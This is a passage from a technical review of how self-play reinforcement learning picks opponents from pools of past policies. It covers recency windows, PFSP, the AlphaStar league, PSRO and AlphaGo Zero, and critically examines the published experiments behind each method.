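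The policy gradient shows how much a one-sided game costs. Let $p$ be the learner's probability of winning, and let $s$ be its advantage in skill over this opponent, on a scale like Elo's where $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. A small gain in skill then changes the win probability by

$$\frac{dp}{ds} = p(1-p)$$

If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the expected result changes by twice this amount, and the variance of a single result is $4p(1-p)$. The number of games needed to detect an improvement is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the change in expected result, and therefore to $1/(p(1-p))$.

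| Learner's win rate | $p(1-p)$ | Games needed, compared with an even match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 |

A baseline doesn't solve this, because the calculation already assumes a perfect baseline. The figures are the same for a learner that loses 99 per cent of its games.

Suppose each snapshot beats the one before it 60 per cent of the time, these advantages add up on the skill scale, and the learner is one step ahead of the newest snapshot. The learner then beats the fifth-newest snapshot 88 per cent of the time and the tenth-newest 98 per cent. If we measure a game's information by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the learner's chance of winning, the average game against a uniformly sampled pool of ten snapshots provides 43 per cent as much information as an even game. This falls to 22 per cent for a pool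 of 20 and 4 per cent for a pool of 100. In the pool of 100, the ten newest snapshots provide 97 per cent of the information but play only a tenth of the games.

This drawback was small for AlphaGo because it started from human play. It matters more when computing time is short, which may be why training against only the latest policy worked slightly better than sampling old checkpoints in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game.

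This calculation assumes that the learner never forgets and that skill is transitive. If either assumption fails, the learner can start losing to old snapshots, and a program that no longer uses them as opponents won't detect it.

A growing uniform pool also reacts more and more slowly to new versions, since the newest of $K$ snapshots plays only $1/K$ of the games. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues analyse such averaging in the disc game, a continuous version of rock-paper-scissors in which each policy is a point on a plane and the centre draws against everything. In latest-only self-play, the learner circles the centre at a constant speed. When it trains against the uniform average of its past, the angle it has covered grows roughly with the square root of training time, so each circuit takes longer than the last, but the cycling doesn't end. The learner also spirals outwards, away from the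 unexploitable centre.

### The recency window

A recency window leaves out the oldest versions and samples uniformly from the rest. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, define it with a single number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. If $v$ is the iteration number of the latest version, the program draws the opponent's iteration number $k$ from

$$k \sim \text{Uniform}(\delta v,\, v)$$

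Setting $\delta = 0$ gives uniform sampling over the whole history, and $\delta = 1$ gives latest-only self-play. Zhang and colleagues call the method δ-uniform self-play. The average opponent comes from the middle of the window, at $(1+\delta)v/2$, so its mean lag behind the latest version is

$$v - \frac{(1+\delta)v}{2} = \frac{(1-\delta)v}{2}$$

At iteration 10,000, the mean lag is 5,000 iterations for $\delta = 0$, 2,500 for $\delta = 0.5$ and 1,000 for $\delta = 0.8$.

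This window grows during training, unlike the one in Unity's toolkit, which holds a fixed number of snapshots. A version saved at iteration $k$ stays in the window until iteration $k/\delta$. With $\delta = 0.5$, the version from iteration 1,000 drops out at iteration 2,000, while the version from iteration 5,000 stays until 10,000. Weak early versions therefore drop out sooner than later ones. The learner may forget how to beat the versions that have dropped out, as happened when Hernandez and colleagues restricted a learner to the newer half of its history.

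### Sumo with ants and humanoids

Bansal and colleagues compared four values of $\delta$ in a simulated sumo match. Each player tries to knock the other over or push it out of a round ring. The winner gains 1,000 points and the loser loses 1,000. Both lose 1,000 after a draw. The researchers used two kinds of body, a four-legged "ant" with eight motorised joints and a humanoid with 17.

The learners used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. At first they also received a reward for basic skills such as standing up, and this reward shrank to zero over 500 iterations. Without it, a beginner would almost never win by chance and would have nothing to learn from.

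For each body, Bansal and colleagues trained one learner with each value of $\delta$ and then played the four against each other, always matching versions that had trained for the same number of iterations. After the first 3,000 iterations, they took 30 versions of each learner, 100 iterations apart, and played 800 games per pairing at each of these points. Each win rate between two learners is therefore based on 24,000 games. The table gives each learner's average results against the other three with the same body. The remaining games were draws.

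| $\delta$ | Opponents in training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| 0.8 | Newest fifth of the history | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| 0.5 | Newest half | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| 0 | Whole history | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

The humanoid trained against the newest half of past policies beat the other three by wide margins. It won 59 per cent of its games against the humanoid trained only against the latest policy and lost 13 per cent. Against the humanoid trained on the whole history, it won 73 per cent and lost 16 per cent. The whole-history humanoid beat the latest-only one, winning 55 per cent of games and losing 37 per cent, but lost to the one trained against the newest fifth.

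With the ant body, the whole-history learner did best, winning about half its games against each of the others and losing about a third. The other three were almost exactly even with each other.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that training against the latest opponent gives the worst results. The humanoid's win rates clearly support this, although the humanoid trained against the whole history of opponents lost just as often as the one trained against only the latest. For the ant, only 2 percentage points separate the latest-only learner from the next two.

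They suggest that results differ between the bodies because an ant that moves at random in a small ring is still a good opponent. A humanoid that moves at random can't stand, so it loses within a few steps. Games against early humanoids would then teach the learner almost nothing, as in the bottom row of the earlier table.

This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and it may be incomplete. If the humanoids could stand by iteration 500, when the reward for standing ended, versions that couldn't stand made up only a sixth of the history at iteration 3,000 and a twelfth at iteration 6,000. Either the humanoids took much longer to learn to stand, or many later versions were also too weak to be useful.

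The larger uncertainty is that the experiment had only one learner per setting. Bansal and colleagues mention that different random seeds often led to somewhat different behaviours. The 24,000 games measure the difference between two particular learners precisely, but not how much two learners with the same $\delta$ would differ. The humanoid's best result, at $\delta = 0.5$, could partly be luck, though its lead over all three rivals is large. The learners also played only each other, so we don't know how they would do against outside players.

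### When two networks learn at once

Two separate networks that train against each other may become unevenly matched, unlike a learner and its copy. Bansal and colleagues saw this in Run to Goal, a game in which two simulated ants start face to face and each tries to reach the goal behind the other first. When each ant trained against the other's most recent version, one became better early on and the other never caught up. Training was more stable when each ant faced random old versions of the other.

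An early lead can become permanent because one-sided games give the losing ant little information about whether it is improving. An ant that wins 1 per cent of its games needs 25 times as many games as an evenly matched one to detect an improvement, and meanwhile its opponent may keep getting better. Old versions of the stronger ant are useful here because they are weak enough for the other ant to beat sometimes. The evidence comes from reward curves in one task, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how often it occurs.

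In *CompetEvo*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) adopted δ-uniform sampling for this reason. They trained simulated ants, bugs and spiders to fight while also changing the length and thickness of their legs, so one side could gain an advantage in body as well as in skill. Their experiments compare animals that could change shape with animals that couldn't, but they don't compare values of $\delta$, so the good results are not evidence for any particular window.

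### Three runs instead of one

Bansal and colleagues found that policies trained for a very long time did well against the kind of opponent they had faced in training but poorly against opponents from runs with a different random seed. To vary the opponents more, they trained several policies at the same time. For each game, they randomly picked a current or past version of one of these policies as the opponent.

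Bansal and colleagues compared three policies trained together as a group with three that had each trained alone by self-play in Sumo. From each set, they took the policy with the highest average reward over the last 500 training iterations, then played the two against each other for 800 games at each stage of training. The policy from the group did significantly better with the humanoid body, but the two were about equal with the ant body. Bansal and colleagues suspect this is because ants behave much the same way in every run.

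The humanoid result suggests that one run's history lacked opponents that two other runs could supply. The comparison is fair in that both sides trained three policies and kept the best. But some of the group's advantage could come from a better choice among its three policies. Their rewards depended partly on games against each other, while the rewards of a policy trained alone reflected only games against its own versions.

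### Reserving games for the newest version

Another way to limit the number of easy games is to keep the whole history but reserve a fixed share of games for the newest version. With $K$ versions in the pool, the newest plays with probability $p$ and each of the others with probability

$$\frac{1-p}{K-1}$$

The mean lag is about $(1-p)v/2$, which is the formula for the recency window with $p$ in place of $\delta$. A window and a mixture can therefore have the same mean lag but train the agent against very different opponents. The next table assumes 100 snapshots saved at equal intervals over 10,000 iterations.

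| Rule | Games against the newest | Games against the oldest half | Mean lag in iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the whole history | 1% | 50% | about 5,000 |
| Recency window, $\delta = 0.6$ | 2.5% | 0% | about 2,000 |
| Newest version with $p = 0.6$, rest uniform | 60% | 20% | about 2,000 |
| Latest only | 100% | 0% | 0 |

With the mixture, the learner plays many evenly matched games and still plays some against its oldest versions. The window provides more variety among recent opponents but does not keep the learner from forgetting how to beat versions outside it.

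Several developers have adopted such mixtures without comparing different proportions. OpenAI Five, a system for the team game Dota 2, played 80 per cent of its games against the latest version, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Rho and colleagues give a range of 0.6 to 0.8 for $p$, but their list of settings shows 0.6 for three of the games and 0.3 for humanoid boxing. The air hockey and boxing learners also trained only against their latest version for the first 2,000 updates.

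To test for forgetting, Rho and colleagues trained each learner three times and played its final policy against its earlier checkpoints, with 1,000 games per pairing. The final policy won or drew more than half its games against every checkpoint, and in boxing it won more than 80 per cent against every earlier version. Counting draws weakens the first result, since a policy that won 20 per cent of its games, drew 40 per cent and lost 40 per cent would also meet that standard. Four people also played five games each against the sumo policy and won two of the 20. These results show that the learners improved, but not that a $p$ of 0.6 was better than 0.3 or 0.

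Haile's *SkyNet* (2026) used a similar mixture for Skyjo, a card game in which most cards start face down. The learner played its current policy in 70 per cent of self-play games and a uniformly drawn past version in the other 30 per cent. It also trained against six hand-written players. Haile writes that the mixture prevents the collapse and oscillation that come from training only against the latest policy.

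The training runs don't establish that the opponent pool steadied learning. In early runs with four self-play games per iteration, the win rate against the hand-written players swung between 25 and 87.5 per cent. The swings stopped after Haile simultaneously raised the number of games per iteration to 32, made the search deepen as training progressed, and added the opponent pool. Eight times as many games could have steadied learning without a pool. The paper's main experiment compares two network designs that both used the pool, so it can't isolate the pool's effect either.

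*ShuttleArena* does compare two ways of sampling. For the first 3 million steps, its badminton players trained mostly against six checkpoints, with a strong bias towards the newest. Progress tended to level off near the end of this stage, possibly because the learner was overfitting to one recent style of play. From there, training continued in two ways. One branch kept the old rule, and the other used a broader mixture:

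| Opponents in the broader mixture | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Versions from the wider history, newer ones more often | 70% |
| Recent versions from the second stage | 15% |
| The newest version from the second stage | 5% |
| Hand-written players | 10% |

The study repeated this with five random seeds and rated the saved players from their results against a shared set of opponents. On average, the branch with the old rule stopped improving at around 3 million steps, while the branch with the broader mixture kept improving until 5 or 6 million. Individual seeds varied, but the difference in the averages was clear.

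This is stronger evidence than a single run per setting, but besides changing the age of the opponents, the broader mixture doubled the share of hand-written players, which could account for some of the gain. The shared test opponents included checkpoints from throughout training, which may have favoured the branch that had trained against a wider range of them. The mixture still favoured newer versions within the history, so the experiment supports broader sampling over a strong recency bias but doesn't test uniform sampling.

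## Sampling opponents by strength or difficulty

A snapshot's age is only a rough guide to how much the learner can gain from playing against it, so ranking-based sampling uses game results to set the probability of drawing each snapshot. The term covers rules based on quality scores, win rates, Elo ratings or a full table of results, though few of them use a snapshot's actual rank.

### OpenAI Five's quality scores

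OpenAI Five played 80 per cent of its games against the latest version and 20 per cent against a pool, which gained a new member every ten iterations. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the rule for choosing among the $N$ members. Each has a quality score $q_i$, and the program draws it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

A new member starts with the highest score in the pool. If the learner loses to a member, nothing changes. If the learner wins, that member's score falls:

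$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}, \qquad \eta = 0.01$$

The division by $p_i$ corrects for how often each member plays. In any one game against the pool, the program draws member $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the learner then wins with some probability $w_i$. The expected fall in the score is therefore

$$p_i \cdot w_i \cdot \frac{\eta}{N p_i} = \frac{\eta\, w_i}{N}$$

and $p_i$ cancels. Suppose a pool has 100 members and the learner beats two of them 80 per cent of the time, but the program draws one in 2 per cent of pool games and the other in 0.2 per cent. Over 10,000 pool games, the more frequent opponent loses about 160 times, and each loss costs it 0.005. The rarer one loses about 16 times at a cost of 0.05. Both scores fall by 0.8. Without the division, the frequent opponent's score would fall ten times as fast just because it played more.

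The correction works only on average. A member with a probability of 0.0001 would lose one point after a single defeat, which would cut its weight by 63 per cent. The scores of rarely drawn members therefore move in large, irregular jumps.

Lasting differences in win rate have a large effect on sampling because the scores are exponents. In a pool of 100, over 100,000 pool games, the score of a member that always loses to the learner drops by 10 points, and the score of one that loses half the time drops by 5. If the two started with equal scores, the program now draws the stronger one about 150 times as often. The paper reports that when the learner was improving quickly, old versions had very low scores and hardly ever played. When progress slowed, the learner met a wide range of past versions.

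OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public. But the paper doesn't compare its sampler with a uniform one, and the team says it settled many details without full tests. We therefore can't tell from these wins how much the quality scores contributed.

### Prioritised fictitious self-play

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, works from win rates directly. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call the rule prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP). They introduced it because uniform sampling wasted many games on players that the learner beat almost every time. If $x_B$ is the learner's probability of beating opponent $B$, the program draws $B$ with probability

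$$\frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates and $f$ is a weighting function. AlphaStar uses two of these functions. The "hard" weighting is $(1-x)^p$, where a larger exponent $p$ concentrates the games on fewer opponents. The "variance" weighting is $x(1-x)$, which is highest for even matches. For a pool of three opponents, with an exponent of 2 as an example, they give:

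| Learner's win rate | Uniform | Hard, $(1-x)^2$ | Variance, $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The hard weighting is the default. It changes what the learner is training for as well as how efficiently it trains. Sampling opponent $k$ in proportion to $(1-x_k)^2$ and following the gradient of $x_k$ is, apart from the step size, the same as reducing

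$$\sum_k (1-x_k)^3$$

which is the sum of the cubed loss rates. Cubing makes one bad matchup count for much more than several slightly imperfect ones. Uniform sampling favours a change that gains 3 percentage points against nine snapshots and loses 20 against the tenth, as an earlier example showed. If the learner starts out beating all ten 90 per cent of the time, the change raises the sum of cubes from 0.010 to 0.030, so the hard weighting opposes it. As the exponent grows, the worst matchup dominates the sum. Vinyals and colleagues accordingly describe the rule as a smooth approximation to maximising the learner's worst result.

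The choice of weighting matters most for rare counter-strategies. Suppose the learner beats 99 opponents 90 per cent of the time, but beats the 100th, which exploits a weakness, only 10 per cent of the time. Uniform sampling gives that opponent 1 per cent of the games, while the hard weighting gives it 45 per cent. The variance weighting also gives it 1 per cent, because win rates of 10 and 90 per cent are equally far from 50 per cent.

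The hard weighting has the opposite weakness when an opponent is far too strong, because the learner then loses most of its games. AlphaStar therefore switches to the variance weighting for main agents that are struggling and for some of the specialised opponents described below.

A main agent, the kind of learner AlphaStar's developers wanted to end up with, plays 35 per cent of its games against current main agents and 50 per cent against all past players under PFSP. The other 15 per cent are against past versions it can no longer beat and opponents trained to exploit main agents. If there are no such opponents, the program uses those games for self-play.

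### What AlphaStar's comparison found

Vinyals and colleagues tested four ways of choosing opponents in a smaller version of the system, with one map, one of the game's three races and no exploiters. They rated each learner using 11,000 games against a separate set of test agents. To measure forgetting, they took the learner's worst result against its past versions and averaged it over the training run.

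| Opponents in training | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, drawn uniformly | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, drawn by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Latest-only self-play produced a much stronger player than either pool did alone, which is consistent with easy games being less useful for training. It also forgot far more, and at a typical point in training some past version beat it more often than not. Mixing in PFSP fixed the forgetting without weakening the player, but the gain was only 21 rating points, equivalent to winning about 52 per cent of games against the latest-only player.

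The case for PFSP over uniform sampling is narrower. When past versions were the only opponents, PFSP was 130 points stronger but only one percentage point better at remembering old opponents. In a more detailed analysis, Vinyals and colleagues found PFSP better on every measure they used, including how hard the resulting players were to exploit. But they didn't test an even mix of self-play and uniform sampling, which might have come close to the best result, since uniform sampling alone prevented forgetting almost as well as PFSP. The published ratings also don't show how much results varied between training runs, so a difference of 21 points could be chance.

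Developers have since used PFSP in other games, such as the fighting game in *FootsiesGym*.

### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

A sampling rule only selects among players already in the pool, so it cannot introduce an attack that none of them has tried. AlphaStar's developers therefore trained extra agents, called exploiters, to find such attacks. The main agents, the exploiters and frozen copies of both form what the developers call a league.

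A main exploiter trains against the current main agents. When its chance of winning is below 20 per cent, it plays some of its games against their past versions instead, under the variance weighting, so that it can improve gradually. Once it beats all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or runs out of time, the program adds a frozen copy to the league and resets the exploiter to the network that imitated human play. A league exploiter looks for weaknesses that the whole league shares. It plays all past players under PFSP, and each time a copy of it is added to the league, it has a 25 per cent chance of being reset. Exploiters don't have to be good all-round players, since one effective trick is enough to expose a weakness that the main agents can learn to fix.

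In the smaller test system, main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Both gains were much larger than the 21 points gained by adding PFSP to self-play.

Nearly all the league's cycles also involved exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70 per cent of the time. Only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Raw counts exaggerate the contrast because most possible trios include an exploiter, but the rates also differ greatly. If each of the three main agents contributed about 86 of the almost 900 players, roughly 2.5 per cent of the trios with an exploiter formed a cycle, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 of the others. Past versions of AlphaStar's main agents were therefore close to transitive among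 themselves. Snapshots from latest-only self-play, which lacks this league's safeguards against cycling, might cycle more.

The drawback is that most of the hardware goes to training opponents. Nine of the full system's twelve agents were exploiters, and each agent ran on 32 of Google's third-generation AI processors for 44 days.

### The same method on a smaller budget

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at Tencent tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with fewer resources. They trained on one map and one race with 288 graphics processors, and estimated that AlphaStar's league processed training data about 50 times as fast.

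PFSP worked, in that the learner consistently overtook its past versions, but the exploiters were ineffective. A training period as long as AlphaStar's would have taken more than ten days. With shorter periods, exploiters that restarted from human imitation were too weak to challenge a main agent that had trained continuously, and the gap widened over time. After five days, all the agents in the copied league relied on much the same five kinds of unit.

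Han and colleagues responded by giving exploiters better starting networks. Some began from networks that imitated one particular human strategy, such as an early rush. Others inherited the weights of the past exploiter that did best against the main agent. A third group inherited from one that won between 20 and 50 per cent of its games against the main agent, so that it was beatable but still a threat. Han and colleagues dropped league exploiters, which couldn't compete. The main agent played 25 per cent of its games against itself, 60 per cent against opponents chosen by PFSP and 15 per cent against past versions it could no longer beat.

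The new league used a much wider range of units over the same five days with the same hardware. After 33 days, the main agent beat almost all the league's earlier players more than half the time. It lost only one game in its matches against three human players ranked diamond or master.

However, the five-day comparison measured variety, not strength. Han and colleagues point out that AlphaStar's agent for this race used only four kinds of unit against the same race, so good play in that matchup may not require much variety.

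They also saw the main agent overfit to one opponent. For a time, it built anti-aircraft defences whenever an opponent walled off its base, before seeing any sign of aircraft. This made sense against a strong exploiter in the league that walled itself in and then attacked quickly from the air, but it could waste resources against other opponents. The hard weighting makes this kind of overfitting more likely because it concentrates the games on whichever opponent is winning.

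### Keeping the highest-rated versions

A less compute-intensive option is to keep only the strongest past versions. Zhao, Yan and colleagues did this in *AlphaHoldem* for heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player form of poker with no cap on bets. They trained one agent, rated its past versions by Elo from games among them, and used the best $K$ as opponents. They don't give the value of $K$. Training took three days on a single computer with eight graphics processors.

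They compared this with four other ways of choosing opponents, keeping everything else the same and using 0.65 billion training samples each time.

| Opponents in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| $K$ best past versions | 1,597 |
| Latest version only | 1,033 |
| Single best past version | 1,024 |
| Recent versions, drawn uniformly | 931 |
| Several agents trained together | 892 |

The lead of more than 500 points is very large. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the more elaborate methods did worse than plain self-play because they need more data. This is especially plausible for the last method, which must spread a fixed number of samples over several agents. But the table gives only one rating per method, with no spread between runs, and Zhao and colleagues don't state the size of the recency window. A different window might have done better, as it did in sumo.

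Zhao and colleagues attribute the "single best past version" method to the 2016 AlphaGo paper. But AlphaGo sampled its opponents at random from past versions, so their results for that method don't test AlphaGo's pool.

Ratings can also hide cycles. In a tournament of 50 card-playing agents in *Alpha-Kitten*, the agent with the highest rating lost to 11 of the other 49. It had earned its rating with big wins over weaker agents. Among the top 20, 15 per cent of all trios formed a cycle. A program that keeps the $K$ highest-rated versions can therefore discard a lower-rated one that beats the current learner.

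### Computing the mixture from a table

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) take account of every pairing. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced the method, which repeats the same steps in each round:

1. Play the stored policies against each other and enter the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to compute a mixture of the stored policies.
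3. Train a new policy as an approximate best response to that mixture, usually with reinforcement learning.
4. Add the new policy to the pool.

*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) calls the table a restricted empirical game, a small simulated version of the full game that contains only the policies found so far. The usual mixture is the Nash equilibrium of this small game. In a two-player zero-sum game, a linear program finds it, as *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) explains. If $M_{ij}$ is the average result of policy $i$ against policy $j$, the program looks for probabilities $\sigma_i$ that

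$$\text{maximise } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \sigma_i M_{ij} \ge v \ \text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_i \sigma_i = 1, \quad \sigma_i \ge 0$$

The number $v$ is the result that the mixture secures against whichever stored policy does best against it.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the pool starts with "always rock". The best response is "always paper". Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the table for these two policies is all paper, and the best response to that is "always scissors". The table now contains all three throws, and its equilibrium is the even mixture, which no opponent can exploit. Fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.17 after twelve rounds.

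Duplicates in the pool also don't change how often equilibrium sampling picks each strategy. If the pool holds ten copies of "always rock" and one each of "always paper" and "always scissors", uniform sampling picks rock in 83 per cent of games, while equilibrium sampling picks it in a third.

Other mixtures turn PSRO into methods that appeared earlier in this report. If the newest policy gets all the weight, each policy responds only to the one before it. Equal weights give fictitious play, one of several older algorithms that PSRO generalises, according to *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021).

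*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey, reports ample evidence that the equilibrium isn't always the best mixture to train against. One reason is that the learner may get no practice against some of the pool. If each version beats all earlier ones, the equilibrium puts all its weight on the newest. If the learner then forgets how to beat an older version, this appears in the table only after the program has frozen the new policy and played it against the whole pool. The survey's remedies include adjusting the new policy so that it also does well against earlier mixtures, and rewarding policies that add variety.

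*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) searches for new rules for computing the mixture using AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and revise programs. The paper uses exact best responses so that noise from reinforcement learning doesn't obscure the differences between rules. The choice of rule is more open beyond two-player zero-sum games because, as *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes, the theoretical guarantees for the equilibrium no longer hold there.

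Filling in the table takes a lot of computation, a problem that *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) highlights. At 100 games per pair, adding the hundredth policy takes 9,900 games, and the full table takes 495,000. With more than two players, the table needs an entry for every combination of policies, which comes to 100,000 entries for five players with ten policies each.

The entries don't go out of date, because both policies in each pairing are frozen. PFSP needs only one win rate per opponent, but those win rates go out of date as the learner changes.

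### When win rates are noisy or out of date

*Alpha-Kitten* combines several remedies for these problems. Its learner plays the two-player version of Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. The program chooses opponents as follows:

```
with probability F:  candidates = fixed opponents only
otherwise:           candidates = whole pool

with probability 0.7:
    draw a candidate with weight max(x * (1 - x), 0.01)
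otherwise:
    draw a candidate uniformly

play 64 games against it
```

Here `x` is the learner's average score in its last 50 games against that opponent. An opponent it has never played gets a weight of 0.25, as if the match were even. The program adds a snapshot every 10,000 games and never removes any.

Fifty games give only a rough estimate of the win rate. If the true rate is 50 per cent, the measured one will usually fall between 36 and 64 per cent. The variance weighting barely changes over that range, since $x(1-x)$ is 0.23 at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. The hard weighting needs more accurate win rates because, with an exponent of 2, the weight at 36 per cent is more than three times the weight at 64 per cent.

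When luck distorts the estimated win rate, the error is also easier to correct if the opponent looks too hard than if it looks too easy, because the learner plays hard-looking opponents more often and stops playing easy-looking ones. For example, a learner with a true win rate of 80 per cent will win its first ten games about one time in nine. The hard weighting would then be exactly zero, and without another source of results the program would never draw that opponent again.

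AlphaStar gets those results from separate machines that keep replaying matches to update its win rates, which takes extra computation. *Alpha-Kitten* instead relies on its minimum weight of 0.01 and on making 30 per cent of its draws uniformly. At the end of training, a pool with 30 fixed opponents and 125 snapshots has 155 members. Not counting the extra draws for fixed opponents, the uniform draws alone select each member about once every 517 blocks, or 33,000 games. That is less than 3 per cent of the 1.25 million games in the run, so no estimate is likely to stay out of date for long.

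Each block has 64 games and the window covers 50, so each estimate comes entirely from the latest meeting and excludes results from when the learner was much weaker. The blocks also suit the learning method, which compares each game with the average result of its block. If the opponent changed within a block, a win over an easy player could look like good play. However, a single block covers only one opponent's weaknesses, much as each of AlphaGo's updates probably did.

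### Old opponents that become dangerous again

Any rule that favours difficult opponents will select easy ones less often, and the learner may forget how to beat some of them. OpenAI Five is slow to correct for this because an opponent's score can fall but never rise. Suppose that, in a pool of 100, an old version's score is 5 points below the others, so the program draws it less than 1 per cent as often as each of them. If the learner then forgets how to beat it and loses every game, the old version's score stays the same while the others fall. If the learner beats the others 60 per cent of the time, their scores take about 83,000 pool games to fall to the old version's level, or more than 400,000 games in total.

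AlphaStar reacts faster because the hard weighting rises as soon as the measured win rate drops. It also reserves up to 15 per cent of games for forgotten versions and past main exploiters. But detecting a drop again takes regular games against opponents that look harmless. *Alpha-Kitten* provides these by choosing opponents uniformly in 30 per cent of the blocks, regardless of how much the agent can learn from them.

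### The limits of choosing from a pool

The variance weighting did not produce the even matches it was meant to in *Alpha-Kitten*. Averaged over the last tenth of each of five training runs, the learners still won between 66 and 82 per cent of their games. The main reason is that past versions and simple fixed players are mostly weaker than the learner, and no weighting can make them stronger.

Part of the gap comes from turn order. The learner always moved first in training, and the first player wins about 63 per cent of games between the trained agents. A win rate of 66 per cent is therefore close to what the learner would have scored against a copy of itself.

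With a pool of past versions, the usual problem is that games are too easy. Opponents are too hard to learn from mainly when the pool includes exploiters or strong outside players. Variance weighting, or an exploiter that starts at a win rate of 20 to 50 per cent, is most useful in those pools.

### Reserving games for fixed opponents

The setting `F` reserves a minimum share of games for fixed opponents, which in *Alpha-Kitten* are other trained agents, a rule-based player and a random player. *Alpha-Kitten* compared two training recipes that were identical except that one had no minimum and the other set `F` to 0.4. It then tested the best saved versions from each.

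| Measure | No minimum | Minimum of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of two language models against the agents | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Agents' win rate against the random player | 89.7% | 93.9% |
| Agents' win rate against the rule-based player | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Average place in a playoff of 20 trained agents | 14.0 | 17.7 |

The agents trained with the minimum did better against all the outsiders and worse against other trained agents. The language models are the fairest test because they were the only outsiders not in the training pool. Training with the minimum halved their score.

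The actual share of fixed opponents was higher than the 40 per cent minimum, because the remaining draws could also pick them. It was still 58 to 60 per cent in the last tenth of training, compared with about 30 per cent in a similar recipe without a minimum. A smaller minimum might have kept most of the gain against outsiders with a smaller loss in the playoff, but the study tested only one value, with one random seed per recipe. It didn't test the 64-game blocks or the 30 per cent uniform share separately, so the only support for those two choices is the reasoning behind them.

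## Training that does without a pool

AlphaGo's successors had no opponent pool, and they became far stronger than AlphaGo. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and used no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

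### One best version plays itself

AlphaGo Zero uses a single network to predict both move probabilities and who will win. Three processes run in parallel during training. The first generates 25,000 games per iteration by having the best version so far play itself. The second trains the network on positions from those games and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The third plays each checkpoint against the best version for 400 games, and the checkpoint becomes the new best version if it wins more than 55 per cent of them.

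The threshold makes a checkpoint less likely to replace the best version by luck. A checkpoint as strong as the best version would pass about one time in 50, while one with a true win rate of 55 per cent would pass about half the time. Until a checkpoint passes, the old best version keeps generating the games, so a bad stretch of training can't degrade the data.

Unlike AlphaGo's learner, the network in training plays only test games, and in the games it learns from, the best version plays both sides. (The "single best past version" method that Zhao and colleagues attributed to the 2016 AlphaGo is closer to AlphaGo Zero.)

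Since both sides are the same network, the program has to create variety in other ways. For the first 30 moves of each game, it picks moves at random in proportion to how often the search tried them. It also mixes random noise, with a weight of 25 per cent, into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that any move might be tried.

Silver and colleagues report smooth progress, without the oscillations or forgetting that earlier work had led them to expect. Their evidence is a curve of Elo ratings, which can hide cycles. The 55 per cent test has the same weakness, because a checkpoint could pass by exploiting the current best version and still lose to an older one.

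AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess), dropped the test. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its use of latest-only self-play, in which a single network is updated continually and its latest weights always generate the games. AlphaZero beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

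The test wasn't necessary for strong play, but the match doesn't show whether dropping it helped or hurt, because AlphaZero also trained on more games of Go, 21 million compared with AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million. AlphaZero searched half as much per move, but it did about twice as much search overall if the games were of similar length.

### Learning from search instead of wins

Both programs could do without a pool partly because they learn their moves from a tree search. In each position, the search explores continuations, using the network to suggest moves and evaluate the resulting positions. The share of the search's visits that each move receives becomes the training target for the network's move probabilities.

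Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The search then tries the first 200 times, the second 1,300 times and the third 100 times, because the second leads to better positions. The target for this position is 12.5, 81 and 6 per cent, and training moves the network towards it by reducing

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

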